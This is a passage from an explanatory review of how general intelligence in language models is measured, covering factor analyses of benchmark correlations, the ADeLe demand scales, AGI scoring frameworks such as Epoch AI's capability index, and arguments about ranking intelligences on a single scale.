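| Burnell and colleagues | 29 | 27 | Factor analysis | Three factors, 82% of variance together |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | Bifactor model | General factor, 65.6%, and one narrower factor |
| Epoch AI | – | Up to 39 | Principal components | First component about 50%, second borderline |
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | Principal components | First component 90%, second not significant |
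| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* | 156 | 10 | Factor analysis | One factor, 75% |

Some of the disagreement comes from the methods. With K tests that correlate at r on average, the first principal component captures at least (1 + (K − 1)r)/K of the variance. Ilić and Gignac's 12 tests correlate at 0.73 on average, so the minimum is (1 + 11 × 0.73)/12, or 75%. Krakauer's method would therefore have raised their figure of 65.6% by at least nine points.

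The same data can also be described by three factors or by one general factor. Burnell and colleagues labelled their factors comprehension, language modelling (predicting the next word) and reasoning. Comprehension correlated with language modelling at 0.43 and with reasoning at 0.51, while language modelling and reasoning correlated with each other at 0.22. Gignac and Szodorai took these positive correlations as a sign of a general factor above the three. The formula for tests A, B and C gives that factor a loading of √(0.43 × 0.51/0.22) on comprehension, which is almost exactly 1, so the general factor would be the same as comprehension. These numbers are rough, because with 29 models the correlation of 0.22 could plausibly be anything from −0.14 to 0.53.

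The choice of models and tests matters more. *ADeLe* (2026), which favours a different method of evaluation, explains that an ability that nearly all models have, or nearly all lack, produces no differences in scores and so never appears as a factor. Burnell and colleagues' sample included models with and without instruction tuning (extra training to follow requests). The tuned models tended to be better at reasoning and worse at language modelling, which helped to separate those two factors. A sample of only tuned models could not show this difference.

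A factor can't appear if no test in the battery measures it. Epoch AI's second component separates models that are good at using computers and carrying out long tasks from models that are good at video and advanced mathematics. The five models that scored highest on it were all versions of Claude, so Epoch AI called it "Claudiness". Ilić and Gignac had no computer-use or video tests, so they could not have found it.

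Krakauer argues that the general factor has weakened. The first component captured 92% of the variance among seven models released between March 2023 and March 2024, but 77% among seven released in the following six months. Krakauer attributes the fall to specialisation, as developers moved from making models larger to building different architectures and adding tools. But seven models are too few to establish a fall of this size. On five tests, 92% corresponds to an average correlation of about 0.90, and a single correlation of 0.90 among seven models has a 95% confidence interval from 0.46 to 0.99. Average scores also rose from 59% to 80% between the two periods. When models approach the top of a test, the differences between them shrink and correlations can fall even without specialisation.

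Krakauer also reports that the correlations left after removing the first component were mostly negative, averaging −0.24, and interprets this as a trade-off between skills. But most of this negative correlation follows arithmetically from removing the component. When the component weights all K tests about equally, as it did here, each model's leftover scores must add up to roughly zero, so a high score on one test has to be offset by low scores on others. The leftover scores then correlate at about −1/(K − 1) on average, which is −0.25 for five tests. The correlations that stayed positive are more informative. Two hard benchmarks, one of competition mathematics and one of graduate-level science, still correlated at 0.59, which suggests that they share something beyond the general factor.

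### From a common factor to a common cause

Krakauer distinguishes psychometric g, a statistical summary of correlations, from psychological g, a single capacity that causes them. Ilić and Gignac lean towards psychological g when they suggest that language models may share an underlying efficiency in processing information. Their data are compatible with this and with several other explanations.

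One objection is that many of the models are related. If 50 developers fine-tune the same base model, the results enter the analysis as 50 cases, even though they inherited most of their abilities from one training run. Ilić and Gignac reply that they discarded 85% of the original models and that the remaining ones differ in training time, data, text encoding and much else. But their last filter compared names and parameter counts, so two descendants of one base model could both remain if their names were different enough. The figure of 591 therefore certainly overstates the number of independent cases. It is less clear whether including related models raises the correlations. One way to find out would be to average the scores within each family of models and correlate the averages.

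The 12 tests are also alike, since all are text-based and either verbal or mathematical. Ilić and Gignac concede that this probably inflated the general factor somewhat, but reply that even the verbal subtests of the Wechsler scales correlate at only 0.55 to 0.60 in people, well below the 0.73 among the AI tests. They also consider whether the AI tests correlate so highly because they are long and reliable, and find that the six shortest correlate at 0.63 on average. They treat these points separately, but 0.63 is only slightly above the human range, so the positive manifold in AI may be hardly stronger than the human one on comparable tests.

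More varied batteries still show a positive manifold. Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.79 between benchmarks in the same category, such as mathematics or coding, and 0.68 between benchmarks in different categories. But Epoch AI warns that a wide range of release dates pushes such figures up. A model from 2019 will score lower than one from 2025 on almost any test, so including both raises the correlations between tests.

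Krakauer removed this effect by subtracting the average trend over time from each benchmark. The first component's share of the variance then fell from 90% to 77%, and all the correlations stayed positive. Kearns made a similar adjustment for the number of model parameters, using 19 reasoning and language tasks. The average correlation fell from 0.64 to 0.48, about the level found in people.

Kearns concludes that the dominant factor in earlier studies is largely a proxy for size, but the results in the thesis do not support so strong a claim. One factor accounted for 72% of the variance that the factors explained. When Kearns included size and converted the scores to a logistic scale, which stretches out differences near 0% and 100%, two factors accounted for 41% and 36% instead. But the conversion alone produced almost the same split. The dominance of one factor in these data therefore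 seems to depend more on the scale of the scores than on the size of the models.

Size and date are only the causes researchers can easily measure. Developers also improve their training data and methods, and try to improve many abilities at once because customers want them all. Epoch AI describes two possible worlds: a "deep" one, in which a single underlying ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, and a "contingent" one, in which the abilities are separate but developers pay to improve each of them. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both. Epoch AI regards Claudiness as slight evidence for the contingent world, since Anthropic concentrated on coding agents and its models did not become exceptional at advanced mathematics as a by-product.

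On tasks that no developer has prepared for, a model's general score should predict performance much better in the deep world than in the contingent world. The novel tasks Gignac demands could therefore also help distinguish the two, although the 12 tests he and Ilić used were all public.

Correlations can even arise without any common cause. Krakauer mentions an old theory by the psychologist Godfrey Thomson, in which each test draws on a sample of many small, independent processes. Suppose there are 100 equally important processes and each test uses 70 at random. Two tests will share about 49, so they should correlate at 49/70, or 0.70. That is close to Ilić and Gignac's average, and factor analysis would find a strong general factor even though no general ability exists. In network models, positive correlations arise because narrow skills support one another, as when better reading helps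 with word problems.

*Unsocial Intelligence* (2024) objects that researchers who look for g in AI carry over a causal claim that is still disputed for humans. This is less of a problem for Gignac than for those who take human g for granted, because he and Szodorai acknowledge that finding a general factor does not prove that an underlying construct exists, and that a network model may describe AI better. They also quote the psychologist Arthur Jensen, who believed strongly in g but denied that it was a psychological process.

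### Experiments that are impossible with people

Psychologists have argued about the cause of g for more than a century, partly because they cannot vary people's brains experimentally and compare the results. Gignac and Szodorai suggest that such experiments are possible with AI. A researcher could vary the speed and efficiency of AI systems and test whether the correlations between their abilities change, as theories that trace g to processing speed would predict.

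Speed would need to be defined differently for AI. A language model on a slower chip gives the same answers later, whereas a slow person may lose track of a problem halfway through. The amount of reasoning a model is allowed to do before it answers is probably a closer equivalent, and testers can already adjust it.

Ilić and Gignac cite work on Google's PaLM 2 by Anil and colleagues, who compared versions with about 4 to 16 billion parameters on 27 benchmarks. Performance improved with size, though not at the same rate on every task. Size can therefore be a common cause of higher scores, but it is a design choice, not an ability. To look for a shared ability, researchers could train otherwise identical models with and without a large amount of mathematics and compare them on unrelated tasks. If the extra mathematics also improved reading or planning, that would be evidence of something general,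 of a kind that correlations among finished models cannot provide.

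## Hernández-Orallo's demand scales and measuring progress toward AGI

A researcher who uses factor analysis needs many models to learn anything about one of them. José Hernández-Orallo, a computer scientist at the Universitat Politècnica de València and the University of Cambridge, has long looked for a way to measure a single system on its own. His book *The Measure of All Minds* (2017) is about evaluating people, animals and machines together. The ADeLe Team, which now develops his approach, cites the book for the idea that all cognitive tasks draw on a moderate number of basic capabilities, which all three may have to different degrees.

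### Common ground with Gignac

A year before Gignac and Szodorai called for AI metrics, Hernández-Orallo co-authored *Evaluating General-Purpose AI with Psychometrics* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2023), which made much the same case. It proposed that evaluators measure constructs that matter for many tasks, because nobody can test a general-purpose system on everything its users will ask of it. Evaluators would identify the constructs by expert judgement or factor analysis, write questions that depend on them, and check that the scores are reliable and valid.

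The two camps differ more over human tests. Gignac and Szodorai recommend the CHC model as a guide to what to test in machines, while Wang and colleagues warn that a sign of intelligence in people may not indicate intelligence in an AI system. People who think quickly tend to have high ability, but small language models usually run faster than large ones without being more intelligent. Wang and colleagues also ask what counts as one test-taker, since a model can play many roles and it is unclear whether a fine-tuned copy is the same "person" as the original. Researchers have to answer this question before they correlate scores across models.

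### How ADeLe works

Hernández-Orallo's group put these ideas into practice with ADeLe ("annotated demand levels"). It appeared in a preprint by Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) and then in *Nature*, as *General scales unlock AI evaluation with explanatory and predictive power* (2026).

A demand scale rates how much of one ability a question requires, from 0 (none) to 5+ (very high). ADeLe has 18 scales. Eleven are for general abilities such as logical reasoning, verbal comprehension and modelling other minds, and five are for fields of knowledge. The other two measure what makes a question harder without requiring more ability: atypicality, which is how unlikely the question is to have appeared in books, tests or on the internet, and volume, which reflects how long the work takes. A separate rating records how hard the answer is to guess. Zhou and colleagues wrote a rubric for each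 scale, with three sample questions for every level, and had GPT-4o apply the rubrics to 16,108 questions from 63 tasks in 20 benchmarks.

They then gave the questions to 15 language models. To measure one ability, they keep only the questions on which no other demand is higher than the one they are studying, so that a failure probably reflects that ability. They plot the model's success rate at each demand level and fit the same kind of logistic curve as in item response theory:

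P = 1 / (1 + exp(a(d − θ)))

The rated demand d replaces the estimated difficulty, and a is still the steepness. The model's ability θ is the demand at which the model succeeds half the time.

Here is an illustration with invented success rates. A model answers 94% of level-2 questions correctly and 30% of level-5 questions. The formula can be rearranged as

ln(P/(1 − P)) = a(θ − d)

The left-hand side is 2.75 at level 2 and −0.85 at level 5. It falls by 3.60 over three levels, so a is 1.2. It reaches zero 2.75/1.2 = 2.3 levels above level 2, at 4.3. Success and failure are equally likely there, so 4.3 is the model's ability. The curve predicts 83% success at level 3 and 59% at level 4. A leaderboard would show the same model scoring about 88% on a test split evenly between levels 2 and 3, but about 45% on one split evenly between levels 4 and 5.

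This helps explain, for example, why a small reasoning model that DeepSeek had distilled from a larger one scored 90.5% on GSM8K, the school mathematics benchmark, but 13.3% on the hard version of an olympiad benchmark. It scored between 4.2 and 4.5 on the three reasoning abilities. A typical GSM8K question demands no more than level 2 of any of them, while the olympiad questions demand about 4 and sometimes 5. The scales therefore treat the ability to reason as a matter of degree.

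The ratings also show what a benchmark tests. Ilić and Gignac assigned each of their 12 tests as a whole to an ability, whereas ADeLe rates every question. Zhou and colleagues checked whether each of 20 benchmarks covered a wide range of demands on the ability it was designed to test and made only low demands on others. None met both conditions. For example, the questions in a civil-service examination meant to test logical reasoning varied most in how much knowledge of applied and social science they required.

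### Predicting success on new questions

Zhou and colleagues trained a simple classifier for each model to predict from a question's ratings whether the model would answer it correctly. They measured its accuracy by AUROC, the probability that the classifier gives a higher chance of success to a randomly chosen question the model got right than to a randomly chosen one it got wrong. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. The table compares their classifier with two others that use the text of the questions. The figures are averages over the 15 models, weighted toward the stronger ones.

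| Questions to predict | Demand ratings | Fine-tuned Llama model | Word embeddings |
|---|---|---|---|
| From familiar tasks | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.81 |
| From new tasks | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.74 |
| From new benchmarks | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.48 |

The demand ratings' advantage grows as the questions become less familiar, which is when prediction is most useful. But the average hides a weakness with reasoning models. On new benchmarks, the figure for GPT-4o fell only from 0.88 to 0.83, while the figure for OpenAI's o1, which the leading models of 2026 more closely resemble, fell from 0.85 to 0.71.

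These figures support the demand ratings more than the ability levels, because the classifier never uses the ability levels. They also don't show that a model has 18 separate abilities. In the preprint, Zhou and colleagues report that six of the scales predict success about as well as the full set.

### One model or a whole population

A factor score depends on which other models are in the sample. Suppose a model scores 70 on a battery where the average is 50 and the standard deviation is 10, which puts it two standard deviations above average. A year later the average has risen to 75, and the same model with the same answers is half a standard deviation below. If its ADeLe ability was 4.3, it would still be 4.3, because researchers calculate it from that model's own answers and the ratings of the questions.

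Zhou and colleagues call measures that shift in this way "populational", and consider them a poor fit for a field that replaces its models every few months. Burnell and colleagues found a different number of factors from Ilić and Gignac, and Zhou and colleagues take this as a sign that such results are unstable. In the supplement to the *Nature* paper, they add that neither study allows more than a rough guess at how a new model or task will turn out. Hernández-Orallo co-authored the study by Burnell and colleagues, so he is criticising a method he has used.

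The criticism about prediction is fair. We may be able to infer from Ilić and Gignac's general factor that a strong model will probably do well on another test, but not which questions it will get wrong. The ADeLe Team goes too far, though, in calling it inconsistent to believe both that language models have only one to three underlying capabilities and that their abilities are "jagged", or very uneven. Factor analysis describes differences between models. If every model were excellent at mathematics and poor at vision, and the better models were better at both, one factor would fit perfectly even though every model was jagged.

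Psychometricians can also stop the scale from shifting by keeping the averages and loadings from one reference sample and scoring later models against them, as IQ test publishers do with a norm group. But these scores would leave out any ability that hardly varied in the reference sample. Zhou and colleagues give the example of reasoning, which may have been of little use for evaluating models until 2024 and became informative once developers trained models to reason step by step. They keep scales that do not yet separate models, in case later models differ on them.

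### Weak points of the demand scales

ADeLe relies on a language model to judge how demanding a question is. On a sample of 900 ratings, GPT-4o agreed well with a human consensus (0.86 on an index where 1 is perfect and 0.7 is usually considered good). But the humans were five of the paper's authors, who knew what the rubrics were meant to capture. Replacing GPT-4o with DeepSeek-V3 changed little, so the results do not depend on one company's model. GPT-4o was also among the 15 models tested, and its results were the easiest to predict. This was also true for the two classifiers that did not use its ratings, which suggests that its role as rater was not the reason.

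The levels are a bigger problem. As a rule of thumb, about one person in 10^(l − 1) should be able to answer a question at level l, which makes level 4 one person in 1,000. Zhou and colleagues suggest the Sally–Anne test as a possible level 4 for modelling other minds, but most five-year-olds can pass it. The test-taker has to realise that Sally will look for her marble where she left it, although Anne moved it while she was away. Zhou and colleagues concede that nobody has yet calibrated the levels against real people, and until someone does, a 4 in one ability can't be assumed to equal a 4 in another. They also treat level 4 as twice as demanding as level 2, which is hard to reconcile with their rule that a hundred times fewer people can answer a level 4 question.

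The scales are least certain for the strongest models. Few questions reach level 5, so ability scores above 5 are extrapolated. The fitting procedure also adds an artificial point for every model, an assumed failure at level 20, and gives that point half of the total weight. The newest models in the study date from around the start of 2025, and the ADeLe Team has called for a new version to keep up with stronger models and agents.

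ADeLe treats novelty as a matter of degree. Gignac would exclude a familiar task, but under ADeLe it gets a low rating for atypicality, which is then taken into account. This is practical, but the rater has to guess from the wording how common a question is, and cannot know what a particular model saw in training. A question that was rare in 2024 is also no longer rare for a model that has since been trained on it.

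### Three other measures of progress

ADeLe gives a profile of a system's abilities but sets no threshold for AGI. Other groups have proposed measures closer to what people usually mean by progress toward AGI. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) scores a system on ten abilities based on the CHC model. Google DeepMind's *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) describes ten cognitive faculties on which to compare AI systems with humans. Epoch AI's capability index, described in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025), combines scores from many benchmarks into one number.

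| Measure | What AGI would mean | What a rising score shows | Treatment of novelty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gignac and Szodorai | Variance that AI systems' scores share | A model has moved up relative to the others in the sample | Required of every task |
| Zhou and colleagues | No threshold | The model copes with higher demands on that ability | Rated for each question |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | Matching a well-educated adult on all ten abilities | The system can do more of what such an adult can do | One ability in ten, plus reworded questions |
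| *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* | Presumably no serious weakness in any faculty | The system has overtaken more of the adult population | Hidden test questions |
| Epoch AI's index | No threshold | Better results on a changing set of benchmarks | No requirement |

Hendrycks and colleagues give each ability 10% of the total score and call 100% AGI. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 57%. Of the 30 points gained, seven came from on-the-spot reasoning, or solving novel problems, and six from mathematics. Another ten came from visual and auditory processing, where GPT-4 had scored zero because the version they assessed could not handle images or sound. A score can therefore rise because the system reasons better or because its developer has added a new kind of input.

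Both models scored zero for storing new long-term memories. Hendrycks and colleagues compare a mind to an engine held back by its weakest part, but their overall score is a sum, so a system could reach 90% with no long-term memory. They acknowledge this and advise evaluators to report the whole profile. The choice of abilities is also open to dispute, because speed and working memory account for a fifth of the score and Zhou and colleagues regard both as uninformative about AI systems. Hendrycks and colleagues can answer that they want to know whether a machine can do what an educated adult can do, and that the list need not match the structure of machine abilities for that purpose.

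They wrote in October 2025 that a score of 100% was unlikely within a year. The project's website lists scores only for GPT-4 and GPT-5, so there is no official measure of how much of the gap later models have closed.

The DeepMind framework compares systems with humans more carefully. Its faculties include attention and metacognition (knowledge and control of one's own thinking), and it considers what a system can do, regardless of how. Google's accompanying announcement, *Measuring progress toward AGI*, proposes to test systems on hidden questions, give the same tasks to a representative sample of adults, and report where each system falls in the human range. This would replace Hendrycks and colleagues' imagined adult with real adults. The comparison would stop being informative once a system outperformed everyone in the sample, which may already have happened in mathematics. Tests for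 some faculties had not yet been written, and Google launched a public competition to design them for five.

Epoch AI's index needs no human test-takers. It uses the item-response formula from psychometrics, but with a whole benchmark in place of a single question. Each model has one capability value, each benchmark has a difficulty and a steepness, and all of these are estimated by finding the values that best reproduce the scores. Models need not have taken all the same benchmarks. If one model took benchmarks A and B and another took B and C, their results on B help put both models on the same scale.

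GPT-5, released in August 2025, scores 150 on this index. Epoch AI put GPT-5.5 Pro at 161.7 in April 2026 and Claude Fable 5 at 162.5 in June. Both later scores have uncertainty ranges of about 159 to 165, so it is unclear which of the two models ranks higher, but both are clearly above GPT-5. Because the zero point is arbitrary, the scores don't mean that Fable 5 is "8% more capable" than GPT-5. The ADeLe Team objects that the scale shifts as models and benchmarks change and that one dimension leaves too much out. For example, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tie on the index, but Hong found that Fable 5.2 did much better on office tasks drawn from Epoch AI's own work. The index also doesn't require tasks to be novel, so training a model for the benchmarks will raise its score too.

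### Can intelligences be ranked on one line?

The philosophers Kendra Chilson and Eric Schwitzgebel reject the idea of a single line in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (2026). They understand general intelligence as the ability to achieve many kinds of goals in many kinds of environments, and argue that any way of reducing this to one quantity is arbitrary. They call AI systems "strange" because they combine superhuman performance with mistakes that few people would make. A foolish mistake therefore doesn't rule out general intelligence, nor does a high score on an IQ test prove it.

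The ranking of two systems can depend on how their abilities are weighted. Suppose one system scores 90 in mathematics and 30 in vision, and another scores 60 and 55. With equal weights, the first system wins by 60 to 57.5. If vision counts for 60% of the total, the second wins by 57 to 54. No fact about intelligence determines which weights are right.

A psychometrician could reply that weights matter little when abilities rise and fall together. Ilić and Gignac's 12 tests correlated at 0.73 on average. If one researcher ranked models by the total of six such tests and another by the total of the other six, the two totals would correlate at about

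(36 × 0.73) / (6 + 30 × 0.73) = 0.94

Two researchers using entirely different tests would then rank the models in nearly the same order. Because of the positive manifold, a single line summarizes that group of models well, even if no single ability causes the correlations.

The reply is weaker for comparisons among a few leading models, whose overall scores are so close that small differences in weighting can change the order. It does not apply to comparisons between people and machines, because a correlation among language models is no evidence that human and machine abilities are related in the same way. Hendrycks and colleagues partly avoid the problem by giving no credit for performance above the level of an educated adult. GPT-5 equals or beats GPT-4 on all ten of their abilities, so it ranks higher whatever the weights, but the size of the gap between their scores, 57% and 27%, depends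 on the decision to count every ability equally.
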